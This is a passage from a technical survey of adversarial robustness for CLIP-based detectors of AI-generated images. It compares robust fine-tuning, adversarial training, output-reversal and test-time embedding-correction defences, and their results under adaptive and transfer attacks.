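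Schlarmann and colleagues tested how much general information the new encoders keep by putting them into LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, and leaving the rest of LLaVA unchanged. LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA, both trained with a limit of 2/255. Under attack at that limit, the scores fell to about 2, 33 and 28.

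The same reasoning covers a detector. If a linear detector with weights w keeps its old layer and threshold, then for every allowed perturbation

$$\big|w^\top z_\theta(x+\delta)-w^\top z_0(x)\big|\;\le\;\|w\|\sqrt{L(x)}$$

An image whose original score was further than ‖w‖√L(x) from the threshold keeps its label under any attack within the limit. If the loss reached zero on every image, the detector would have its original clean accuracy under attack, even though the encoder was trained without information about the detector's task. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound for text prompts. On a clean image, the cosine similarity with any prompt changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new embeddings, divided by the longer of their lengths.

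### How much the imperfect fit can lose

In practice the loss stays well above zero. The mean squared distance between an attacked image's embedding and its clean target was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 103.9 after fine-tuning at 2/255, and 81.9 after fine-tuning at 4/255. These correspond to typical distances of about 30, 10 and 9. Fine-tuning also moved the embeddings of clean images, by a mean squared distance of 32.7 at 2/255 and 47.6 at 4/255, or typical distances of about 5.7 and 6.9.

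The new encoder could still have lost real-versus-fake information, because the squared distance weights all directions equally. Suppose the average real and average fake embeddings are 11 units apart, and the new encoder moves both averages to the midpoint. Each image then moves 5.5 units, which adds about 30 to the squared distance. That is less than the 32.7 measured, so the encoder could have lost the whole difference between the averages and still fit this well.

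The loss can even favour deleting it. Suppose real images lie at −h along one direction and fakes at +h, an attacker can move any image by up to ρ along it, and the encoder can only multiply this coordinate by a number a between 0 and 1. The largest distance from the target is then

$$(1-a)\,h+a\,\rho$$

This is a straight line in a, so when ρ is smaller than h, the best choice is a = 1, which keeps the direction intact. When ρ is larger than h, which is exactly when an attack can carry a fake past the midpoint between the classes, the best choice is a = 0, which puts real and fake images at the same point. A real encoder can also learn to extract the same information from pixels in a way that is harder to disturb. But FARE's training does little to encourage this for real-versus-fake information, because ImageNet consists of photographs and the loss never acts on generated images.

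### Robust encoders in fake-image detectors

Only an experiment can show how much of the detection signal a robust encoder retains. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) ran a suitable experiment in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, first released as *Fake It Until You Break It*. They replaced the CLIP encoder in Ojha and colleagues' detector with one of the two FARE encoders and trained a new linear layer on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

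The attack limited perturbations to 8/255. It computed them on a group of other detectors and randomly resized the image at each step, which helps a perturbation transfer. The table gives AUROC on clean and attacked images. Chameleon contains only generated images that human viewers mistook for real.

| Test images | Original CLIP, clean / attacked | FARE at 2/255, clean / attacked | FARE at 4/255, clean / attacked |
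|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.959 / 0.000 | 0.925 / 0.678 | 0.889 / 0.778 |
| Chameleon | 0.792 / 0.000 | 0.737 / 0.540 | 0.665 / 0.583 |
| GPT-4o | 0.992 / 0.000 | 0.988 / 0.850 | 0.977 / 0.911 |
| Average | 0.914 / 0.000 | 0.884 / 0.690 | 0.844 / 0.757 |

Most of the real-versus-fake information survived, so the worst case permitted by the loss did not occur. On clean images, the detector's score fell by an average of 0.030 with the milder encoder and 0.070 with the stronger one. With the stronger encoder, the drop was only 0.015 on GPT-4o images, which were easy to classify, but 0.127 on Chameleon. Fine-tuning seems to discard the information needed to detect the hardest fakes.

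This attacker had no access to the robust encoder. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same defence against white-box attacks, also at 8/255. On ProGAN images, accuracy was 81.0% without an attack, 3.4% under PGD and about 2% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, a benchmark with fakes from eight generators, the corresponding figures were 79.8%, 11% and 8%. Only under the Carlini-Wagner attack did accuracy stay high, at about 75% to 77%. Without the defence, clean accuracy was 98.8% on ProGAN and 91.8% on GenImage, so the defence lowered it by about 18 and 12 points.

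Oddly, the encoders trained at 2/255 and 4/255 had identical clean accuracy on both datasets and nearly identical accuracy under every attack, whereas Mavali and colleagues found clear differences between them. The near-total failure under PGD is still plausible, since 8/255 is two to four times the limit used in fine-tuning. Neither study reports a white-box attack at 2/255 or 4/255, where the encoders should do best.

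Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger CLIP-style encoder in the same way for a system that traces where images come from (*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*). They trained it for 20,000 steps at 4/255 and attacked the detector with a 100-step attack related to PGD. The table gives average accuracy (%) across four commercial generators, with each generator's fakes tested alongside an equal number of real images.

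| Detector | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robust fine-tuning | 71.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| After robust fine-tuning | 64.4 | 84.5 | 83.7 |

The attacked figures can't be worst-case accuracies, because the fine-tuned detector did 20 points better on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The clean figures are more informative. After fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points on average, and from 97.2% to 84.7% on DALL·E 3, the only generator whose images the original detector recognised well.

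The same project shows why the frozen copy matters. Singhi and colleagues also fine-tuned a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone crops or compresses an image. At first they trained the network to match its hash of each attacked image to its own current hash of the clean version. The network learned to give every image the same hash, which reduces the loss to zero. Training worked once they took the target hash from a frozen copy of the original network.

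### Collapse under adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses labels and has no frozen copy of the encoder. Detectors of AI-generated images trained this way often give the same output for every image, although the labels should prevent this. Zhang and colleagues trained four detectors on two datasets with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and RAT, a variant that adds random noise to the weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent on ProGAN for CNNSpot, a convolutional detector, and for the CLIP-based detector of Ojha and colleagues.

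| Training | CNNSpot, clean | CNNSpot, PGD | CLIP-based, clean | CLIP-based, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 50.6 | 49.9 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 50.1 | 6.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| RAT | 50.2 | 0.9 | 98.3 | 0.2 |

CNNSpot lost its ability to detect fakes during PGD training. Its loss fluctuated around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that gives every image a 50% chance of being fake. Weaker training attacks did not help, and clean accuracy stayed at about 51% even with a limit of 1/255.

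Unlike the other detectors, the CLIP-based detector kept nearly all its clean accuracy with TRADES and RAT, but it gained almost no robustness against PGD. Its design freezes the encoder. If only the linear layer was free to change, that would explain the result, because adjusting w does not make the shift smaller. On GenImage, however, its clean accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues describe collapse as consistent across detectors and training methods, which is too strong a claim given their results with CLIP.

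Collapse also depends on the images. Sun and colleagues trained detectors on five collections of faces, three real and two generated. Without adversarial training, PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0% on all five. With it, accuracy under PGD was between 89% and 100% on four collections and 71% on the fifth, SDFace, where clean accuracy fell from 100% to 83%. The face-video detectors that Khan and colleagues trained with attacks did not collapse either. But when Sun and colleagues used varied images based on ImageNet, the detector gave every image the same answer and scored 67.62% with or without an attack.

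Sun and colleagues suggest that faces follow fairly fixed patterns, which makes inconsistencies in generated faces easier to learn. Their datasets may also have made the task easier, because each collection was entirely real or entirely generated. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising a collection's lighting or editing style, and these coarse differences may survive a perturbation that hides a generator's traces. The benefit also depends on how closely the training data match the test data, and *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports that adversarial training can reduce robustness when the two differ.

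### The explanation through mutual information

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For features Z and the authenticity label Y it is

$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|Z)$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. If an attack changes the features from Z to Z̃ = Z + ΔZ, they argue that

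$$I(\tilde Z;Y)\approx I(Z;Y)+I(\Delta Z;Y\,|\,Z)$$

On this account, adversarial training tries to increase the information in attacked features, which is the sum of the information in clean features and whatever the shift adds. Zhang and colleagues estimated both terms while training a ResNet-50 with attacks, first on real and generated images and then on photographs of cats and dogs. The shift added little information on either task. On the real and generated images, the information in clean features failed to rise and fluctuated around zero. They conclude that the features of real, fake, clean and attacked images had become entangled, and plots of the features showed the same mixing. The comparison with cats and dogs is evidence that having only two classes does not cause the collapse.

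The equation is doubtful. Mutual information is never negative, so if the equation held exactly, attacked features would always carry at least as much information about the label as clean ones. For a counterexample, let Z be +1 for fakes and −1 for real images, and let the attack move every feature to 0. The clean features carry one bit about the label and the shift adds nothing once Z is known, so the equation gives one bit for the attacked features, but they carry no information. The derivation assumes that knowing the sum Z + ΔZ reveals as much about the label as knowing both Z and ΔZ, which an attack can prevent.

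The estimates have a related problem because Zhang and colleagues calculate I(Z;Y) as H(Y) minus the detector's classification loss on clean images. With balanced classes H(Y) is 0.69, so a loss stuck at 0.69 gives an information estimate of zero. The curves therefore show only that the detector has stopped learning, not why it stopped.

Mavali and colleagues give a more direct reason. Detectors often rely on faint traces left by the generator, and these get fainter as generators improve. In support, Zhang and colleagues found that the same perturbation limit produced larger feature shifts in detectors of generated images than in the cat-and-dog classifier. If an attacker can make every fake look real to the network and every real image look fake, the network's best output is a constant 50%, and adversarial training will converge to it. It is unclear whether this holds at limits as small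 as 1/255. Training may instead get stuck at the constant output even though a better solution exists.

Changing the detector's input can avoid the collapse. Sun and colleagues used a diffusion model to turn each image into noise and rebuild it, then gave the detector only the difference between the original and rebuilt images. This difference tends to be smaller for generated images. With adversarial training on these differences, accuracy on the ImageNet-based set was 98.7% without an attack and 98.1% with one, but on a second varied dataset, accuracy without an attack was only 57%. In their training procedure, PGD also computes gradients through the detector but not through the diffusion model, so the attack is not adaptive.

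### TRIM: reversing suspicious answers

Zhang and colleagues propose not training the detector against attacks and instead making use of its fragility. Their method, TRIM, checks for signs that an attack has succeeded and, if it finds them, reverses the detector's output. Because there are only two classes, reversing a wrong output corrects it.

The first check uses the entropy of the output. For a detector that gives an image probability p of being fake, this is

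$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is close to zero when the detector's confidence is high and peaks at 0.69 when p is 50%. White-box attacks such as PGD tended to produce wrong answers with extremely high confidence, while gradient-free attacks left images near the threshold. TRIM therefore reverses the detector's answer when the entropy is too low or too high. For the CLIP-based detector, the bounds were 0.000001 and 0.6, so TRIM reverses answers with confidence above about 99.99999% or below about 71%.

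TRIM applies a slight blur, a random crop and a horizontal flip to images that pass this check. If the output changes by more than a set amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, TRIM reverses the original answer. The transformations are meant to disrupt a perturbation but have little effect on the evidence in a clean image.

Across four detectors and six attacks, TRIM averaged 92.0% accuracy on ProGAN and 84.0% on GenImage, compared with 58.1% and 55.1% for the best rival defence. It reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.6 to 3.5 points on ProGAN and by 3.4 to 10.1 points on GenImage, where the CLIP-based detector fell from 91.8% to 85.2%. Some loss is unavoidable with this rule, because a detector can classify a clean image correctly with less than 71% confidence.

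With TRIM, the CLIP-based detector correctly classified 100% of ProGAN images under PGD and 98.2% of clean ones. When the detector was trained on ProGAN and tested on GenImage, its accuracy was 99.4% under attack and 66.4% without. These scores mostly reflect the use of a PGD attack that doesn't account for the defence. The attack pushes images so far towards the wrong class that reversing the detector's answer gives the correct label, even for images the detector would have misclassified without the attack.

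An attacker who knows about the entropy check can stop earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PGD at 1/255 and a low-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the entropy check alone, the CLIP-based detector's accuracy was 25.3% on ProGAN and 14.0% on GenImage. With the full method, it was 87.5% and 57.8%. They call these attacks adaptive, but both are weaker versions of standard attacks, and neither computes gradients through the blur, crop and flip.

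The reversal also creates a new weakness. An attacker can perturb a fake so that the detector assigns it a probability above 99.99999% of being fake, and TRIM will then label it real. PGD can already produce confidence this high in the wrong answer, so it can probably do the same for the right one.

### Aligning groups of embeddings

FARE and TeCoA compare one attacked image at a time with its target. *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) found that this leaves altered copies of the image, such as crops or versions with changed colours, less well protected. After TeCoA training, attacks on these copies moved the embedding further from the clean original than attacks on the image itself did, and the difference grew with the perturbation limit.

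Their method treats an image and 20 altered copies as a group. It computes the covariance matrix Σ of the group's 21 embeddings, scales it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and turns it into an approximate projection onto the directions in which the group varies most:

$$\psi(\Sigma)=I-(I-\Sigma)^{\eta}$$

An eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − (1 − λ)^η. With η = 50, a direction with 20% of the variance gets a weight above 0.999, and one with 0.1% gets about 0.05. The result is close to UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the group's main directions. Computing it doesn't require singular value decomposition, which is slow and gives unstable gradients here.

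The distance between a clean group of images and an attacked group is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of their matrices. If each group varied along a single line and the lines met at an angle t, this distance would be 2 sin² t. Training reduces this distance for the attacked images from every step of PGD, not just the last. It also aligns each image group with a group of prompts that name its class in different words, and pushes the image group away from prompts such as "This is not a photo of a cat". Using the same perturbation for all 21 images in a group cut the time per pass through the data from 243 minutes to 96 and hardly changed the results.

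The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 15 image-recognition datasets, after fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet only. PMG-FT is an earlier method that uses the original CLIP to guide fine-tuning. Both training and testing used PGD attacks at 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9 | 7.2 |
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 |
| PMG-FT | 57.4 | 39.7 |
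| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| Subspace alignment | 61.7 | 43.9 |

Subspace alignment beat every sample-by-sample method on both measures. Part of the gain comes from using subspaces. When Dong and colleagues compared the covariance matrices directly, without turning them into approximate projections, accuracy fell to 60.2% on clean images and 40.9% under attack.

The advantage shrinks as attacks get stronger. With perturbations limited to 4/255 in training and testing, subspace alignment reached 38.5% accuracy on clean images and 18.4% under PGD, compared with 37.8% and 17.0% for PMG-FT. At this limit, all the methods lost more than 26 points of CLIP's original clean accuracy. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) improves robustness on 16 datasets by computing the training attacks with richer text descriptions instead of simple prompts. It reports that perturbations computed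 with a plain cosine similarity may fail to fool CLIP when such descriptions replace the simple prompts.

Group-level invariance falls between pair-level and dataset-level invariance. Matching subspaces is looser than matching pairs because it constrains the directions in which a group varies, but not where each embedding lies along them. If an attack multiplied every embedding in a group by −1, the group's covariance matrix would not change, so the subspace distance would be zero and would miss the sign-flipping attack, as HSIC does.

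Dong and colleagues tested their method on recognising categories such as animals, foods and cars, and findings in chest X-rays, but not on telling real images from generated ones. Their loss pulls image embeddings towards the embeddings of object class names, whereas NS-Net improved detection by removing the directions that captions describe. A version for fake-image detection would need groups labelled real or fake, and image alterations mild enough to preserve the generator's traces.

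## Test-time correction: moving an attacked embedding back

Fine-tuning an encoder changes the embedding of every image, including clean ones. Test-time correction leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts individual embeddings as images arrive. Because the defender can't know in advance which images have been attacked, most methods first compute a warning signal and correct an image only if the signal crosses a threshold.

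Nearly all tests of these methods have CLIP name the object in a picture by matching the picture to text prompts. The accuracies below are for naming the right category, not for telling real images from fakes.

### CLIPure: moving to a likelier place

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that attacks push embeddings to places where clean embeddings are rare. Their method estimates how likely each embedding is and moves it somewhere more likely, without using a warning signal. They chose to do this in CLIP space after comparing clean and attacked versions of 512 ImageNet photographs. A diffusion model of the pixels barely separated the two sets, but likelihoods estimated from CLIP embeddings separated them clearly.

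The method comes in two versions. CLIPure-Diff borrows a component of the image generator DALL·E 2 that learned to produce CLIP image embeddings from text. It adds random noise n to the embedding z and has the network predict that noise. The smaller the error, the likelier the embedding:

$$\log p(z) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat n(z_t, t, b) - n\big\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here z_t is the noisy embedding, t sets the amount of noise, and b is the text embedding of "a photo of a." with no object named. CLIPure-Cos treats the cosine similarity between z and b as the log-likelihood, so it needs no generator and is only 14% slower than plain CLIP. CLIPure-Diff takes about 28 times as long as CLIP.

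Both versions then split the embedding into a length r and a direction u, and change the direction:

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial u}, \qquad z \leftarrow r\,u$$

Zhang and colleagues take ten steps with η = 30, rescaling u to length one after each step. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine, so length carries no information about the category. When they updated the whole vector, including its length, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

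The first results reported for CLIPure are no longer valid, because Zhang and colleagues later found a fault in their own attack. In those results, CLIPure-Cos averaged 67.4% on 13 datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 32.4% for FARE. Each correction step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the correction needs second derivatives. A software setting had left these out, and the attack failed because its gradients were wrong.

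They retested with the gradient-free Square attack at 8/255. Across the same 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6% accuracy, the same as undefended CLIP, while CLIPure-Diff kept about 60%. CLIPure-Diff's clean accuracy was 71.1%, compared with CLIP's 73.5%. Its accuracy then fell to 0.1% under an attack that runs the correction normally but computes gradients as if the correction left the embedding unchanged. CLIPure-Diff seems to resist attackers who can only query the system, but not those who can compute gradients, which CLIP's public weights allow.

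CLIPure-Cos fails because its steps overshoot b. The gradient of the cosine is perpendicular to u and lies in the plane of u and b, so each step rotates the embedding within that plane. With η = 30, one step turns it by almost a right angle. An embedding 75 degrees from b turns by 88 degrees and ends up 13 degrees past b. The next step turns it back by 82 degrees, to 69 degrees from b on the original side.

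Zhang and colleagues use this oscillation to explain why clean accuracy survives such large steps. It may also explain why robustness doesn't improve. The corrected embedding is always a mixture of the original embedding and b, and adding b raises the similarity with every class prompt by roughly the same amount, so the ranking of the classes hardly changes, whether or not it was right to begin with.

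### ATAC: reversing a consistent shift

The method in *ATAC* needs no estimate of likelihood. It makes five altered views of the image, namely a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, and computes the difference d_i between each view's embedding and the image's own. With an attacked image, the differences tend to agree on a direction, roughly back to where the clean embedding was. With a clean image they scatter. The warning signal is the average cosine between the differences and their mean d̄:

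$$\tau = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i, \bar d)$$

Five identical differences give τ = 1, and five perpendicular ones of equal length give 0.45. ATAC intervenes when τ exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of about 0.65 if the differences have equal length. It then moves the embedding by seven times the average difference, towards the views and well beyond them, and rescales the result to length one.

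Because of the rescaling, the factor, set to seven here, makes little difference once it is above about three. The threshold matters much more, and values of 0.7 or lower ruin clean accuracy. The choice of views matters too. In a test on five datasets, replacing the flip and rotations with colour changes lowered robust accuracy from 76.6% to 2.7%.

On 13 datasets, under PGD at 4/255, ATAC raised average accuracy from 0.1% to 80.9%, while the best rival test-time defence reached 33.1%. On clean images, ATAC scored 60.2%, compared with 62.6% for plain CLIP. Its accuracy was 20 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which is odd, but *ATAC* explains the gap convincingly. Ordinary PGD raises the loss on the correct class, so it moves the embedding directly away from that class. The direction of the shift therefore indicates the correct class, and reversing the shift can bring the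 embedding closer to that class than the clean image's embedding was.

To test this, the experiments varied how much the attack depended on the correct label. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six datasets.

| Attack | Plain CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops at the first error | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Pushes the embedding away from its start, ignoring labels | 10.0 | 37.5 |
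| Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

A stronger attack was easier to correct, but attacks that made less use of the correct label were harder. ATAC lost more than half of its robustness under the last two attacks. It is hard to know which row is the best guide for a fake-image detector, because with only two classes, pushing a fake away from "fake" is the same attack as pushing it towards "real".

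An attacker who knows about ATAC can reduce accuracy much further. One adaptive attack makes the views agree so that the correction runs, and maximises the loss that remains afterwards. It lowered average accuracy on another six datasets from 76.7% to 7.2%. A second attack is designed to fool CLIP while keeping τ low enough to avoid triggering the correction. It left average accuracy at 24.3%, probably because raising the loss in the usual way creates the consistency that the attacker is trying to avoid.

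### Blur, noise and an implanted probe

Three methods from 2026 use different warning signals. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's embedding with that of a blurred copy. Blurring removes medium and high frequencies, which changes clean embeddings little but attacked ones sharply. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is below 0.85, the method computes its own perturbation, limited to 4/255. Over three gradient steps, this perturbation moves the image's embedding towards that of the blurred copy and away from its starting point. The method keeps the best version it tries.

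This signal may be weaker for a fake-image detector. Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP's object recognition needed a limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as ordinary attacks did at 2/255. But De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations against CLIP-based detectors had most of their energy at medium to low frequencies, where blurring removes less.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, use random noise. They measure how far the embedding moves under weak noise and under stronger noise, and compute the relative increase

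$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}$$

This tends to be larger for attacked images, and larger still for stronger attacks. The method adds a measure of how much CLIP's predictions change when the image is slightly altered, and corrects the embedding when the sum reaches 0.7. The correction averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding twice the distance to that average. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042r, so images that seem more strongly attacked get a stronger correction.

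The adjustable noise keeps the method working as attacks grow stronger. Across 12 datasets, its robust accuracy stayed between 58% and 61% for perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255, while a fixed noise level gave 47% at 1/255 and 11% at 16/255. But Malik and colleagues computed every attack against undefended CLIP, so these figures apply only to attackers who don't know about the correction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, do alter CLIP slightly. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a model, and here the defender plants one that attacks will set off. Wang and colleagues average the change that PGD causes inside the encoder's sixth layer over 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked photographs. They keep the part of this average that lies in directions clean images rarely use, and call the result the trigger t. They then change one weight matrix:

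$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|^2}$$

Activity along t now produces an extra output along a chosen direction y. When that output reaches 1.93, the method perturbs the image in three steps. The first two move the image's embedding away from where it started, and the third moves it towards the directions typical of clean images. The first two steps matter most, since removing them lowers robust accuracy from 52.3% to 22.3%.

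The trigger depends on the average shift, so an attacker can try to avoid moving the embedding in that direction. When Wang and colleagues modified the attack to penalize the probe's response, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. This drop is smaller than ATAC's, but the attack was also much weaker, at 1/255.

All four methods have results for ten-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The datasets overlap but are not identical, and the last two methods used a different CLIP encoder from the first two, so small differences mean little.

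| Method | Datasets | Clean, plain CLIP | Clean, with method | Attacked, plain CLIP | Attacked, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 13 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 3.2 | 60.0 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Contrastive Spectral Rectification | 16 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 1.0 | 58.1 |
| Backdoor as Probe | 16 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 1.0 | 52.3 |

### Could correction erase the traces of generation?

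A correction can discard a lot of fine detail and still leave a picture of a dog closer to "dog" than to "cat". But the traces that show an image is generated may be as faint as the perturbation, so correction might remove them too. None of the five papers reports whether these traces survive.

Blurring helps only to the extent that the attack's perturbation uses frequencies the generator's traces don't, because a blur keeps a fixed share of each frequency regardless of its source. Suppose a detector gives real images a score of −1 and fakes +1, with the threshold at 0, and an attack lowers a fake's score by 3, to −2. If the traces and the perturbation use the same frequencies and the blur keeps a fifth of each, the attacked fake moves to −0.4, which the detector still classifies as real. The unattacked fake moves to +0.2 and real images to −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to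 0.4.

In object recognition tests by Nie and colleagues, plain blurring lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 83.5% to 81.3% on Caltech-101, a set of broad categories. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.0% on car models and from 23.1% to 17.8% on aircraft models. The drop was larger where the categories were more alike, and the difference between a photograph and a good fake may be finer still. But the CLIP-based detector that De Rosa and colleagues tested did well on heavily filtered images, so not all the evidence that an image is fake is in fine detail.

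Averaging over noisy copies has a similar effect. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding varies as sin(kx) as the image moves a distance x along some pattern of pixels. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sin\big(k(x+\sigma n)\big) = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(kx)$$

where n is standard Gaussian noise. A slow response with kσ = 0.2 keeps 98% of its strength, and a fast one with kσ = 2 keeps 14%. Adversarial perturbations work because the embedding responds sharply to tiny changes in the pixels, so averaging suppresses them. If CLIP picks up a generator's faint traces through equally sharp responses, averaging suppresses those too.

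Moving past the average makes this worse. If the altered copies keep a share q of some component, and the correction moves the embedding α times the distance to their average, that component ends up multiplied by

$$1 - \alpha(1 - q)$$

ReACT-CLIP uses α = 2, so its correction reverses any component if the copies keep less than half of it. ATAC uses α = 7, which raises that threshold to six sevenths of the component kept by the views.

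In the example with scores of +1 and −1, suppose ATAC's views keep all of the generator's traces but only half of the perturbation. The correction multiplies the perturbation's −3 by −2.5, so the attacked fake scores 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 and is clearly classified as fake. Now suppose the views keep only half of both. The attacked fake goes from −2 to +5 and is still classified as fake, but an unattacked fake goes from +1 to −2.5 and is classified as real. The correction then works like TRIM, which reverses suspicious answers, so it gives the right answer only if the warning signal is right.

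The high clean accuracies in these papers are therefore weak evidence that the corrections are harmless, because the corrections seldom run on clean images. Malik and colleagues tested an earlier averaging method with and without a warning signal, measuring accuracy only on object categories. Plain CLIP scored 66.5% on clean images. Accuracy was 62.7% with the signal and 50.6% when the method corrected every image, a loss of 16 points. It is unknown how often unattacked generated images would set off the signals.

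A different problem with moving embeddings towards typical ones, as CLIPure does, is that this could make fakes look more real. If a likelihood model has learned mostly from photographs, the most likely embeddings near a fake may be those of real photographs of similar scenes. The correction would then push the fake in the same direction as the attack. A fake already among real images would look typical, so the correction would leave it there.

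Some evidence suggests that attacked fakes look typical. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) measured how far attacked fake faces lay from the usual features of real and fake images in two detectors. In the detector built on the encoders SigLIP and DINOv2, this distance separated attacked images from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.515. Real photographs saved as JPEGs were further from the usual features than attacked fakes.

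One could test directly whether correction erases the traces by switching off the warning signal, so that the method corrects every image, and measuring how much of the detection signal remains. This test would take fairly little work and would show how much a correction destroys when it runs.

### Flagging attacks without recovering the label

Kim, Kim and Woo based their experiments on a deepfake competition at ImageCLEF 2026. For its generation task, they made 1,002 fake faces and perturbed them at 2/255 against 12 detectors at once. The faces evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and other participants' detectors 58% of the time. They then asked whether existing detectors could flag such images as attacked, even if they could not recover the right answer.

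In their first attempt, they cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed. A classifier trained on these 24 changes recognised attacked images with an AUROC of 0.98. But compressing a real photograph as a JPEG changed the outputs in almost the same way. On the competition's test images, the classifier's false-positive rate was 87% for images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 7% for those at 90 or higher.

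Purification worked better. Kim and colleagues passed each image through a median filter, which replaces every pixel with the median of its small neighbourhood, and measured how much a detector's score changed. They compared six detectors built on the same CLIP encoder but fine-tuned in different ways. Only Effort's score change was a broadly reliable signal, separating attacked from clean images with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.98 across four sources of attacked images. This signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70, which is a serious limitation because many websites recompress uploaded images.

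A large change in score also doesn't show whether the original image was real or fake. If a platform treated every flagged image as fake, anyone could discredit a real photograph by adding a perturbation to it.

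## How the defences are tested: unseen attacks, new data and attackers who know the defence

Most removal methods learn from examples of attacks, but an attacker can use one that isn't among those examples. Suppose a projection deletes the direction in which one attack shifts every embedding. If a second attack shifts them at an angle t to that direction, the projection leaves a fraction sin t of the second shift's length, which is half at 30 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees. Adversarial feature learning and kernel debiasing have the same weakness because they penalise only the traces of S that appear in the training set. Krakover and colleagues similarly say that methods for flagging attacked images generalise poorly to other attacks if they look for the characteristics of particular ones.

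A fair test uses an attack method that was absent from training. It also uses fakes from a generator absent from training, because a map that removes attack-induced shifts may preserve one generator's traces and delete another's. It uses a new dataset, because a detector can succeed on familiar data by recognising where the images came from. It also includes perturbations computed on a substitute model (a surrogate) that the defender did not use, because perturbations vary with the model that produced them. Changing one of these conditions at a time shows which change causes a failure.

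### Training on one attack and facing another

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark from January 2026, varies the attack, the substitute model and the dataset. It covers five detectors of manipulated faces, all trained on FaceForensics++ and none based on CLIP. The three attacks are PGD, its one-step version FGSM, and FPBA, an attack on deepfake detectors that works on both pixels and frequencies. All three limit perturbations to 9/255. In adversarial training, a fifth of the training images are attacked.

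The table gives the average percentage of attacked FaceForensics++ images that the five detectors misclassified. The attacker computed each perturbation on the ordinarily trained version of the detector being tested.

| Attack used in training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
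| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Training on one attack almost eliminated errors under that attack, but the other two still caused errors on about 30% to 52% of images. FGSM is normally weaker than PGD, yet detectors trained on PGD mislabelled 31% of FGSM images. They seem to have learned PGD's particular pattern without becoming less sensitive to small perturbations in general. The last row contains no unseen attack, but when the training set included only two of the attacks, the third caused errors on 30% to 36% of images.

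The benchmark then used Celeb-DF v2, a dataset not used in training. The next table shows the error rate averaged over the three attacks, with perturbations computed either on the same design as the detector being tested or on the other four designs.

| Attack used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other designs | Celeb-DF v2, same design | Celeb-DF v2, other designs |
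|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
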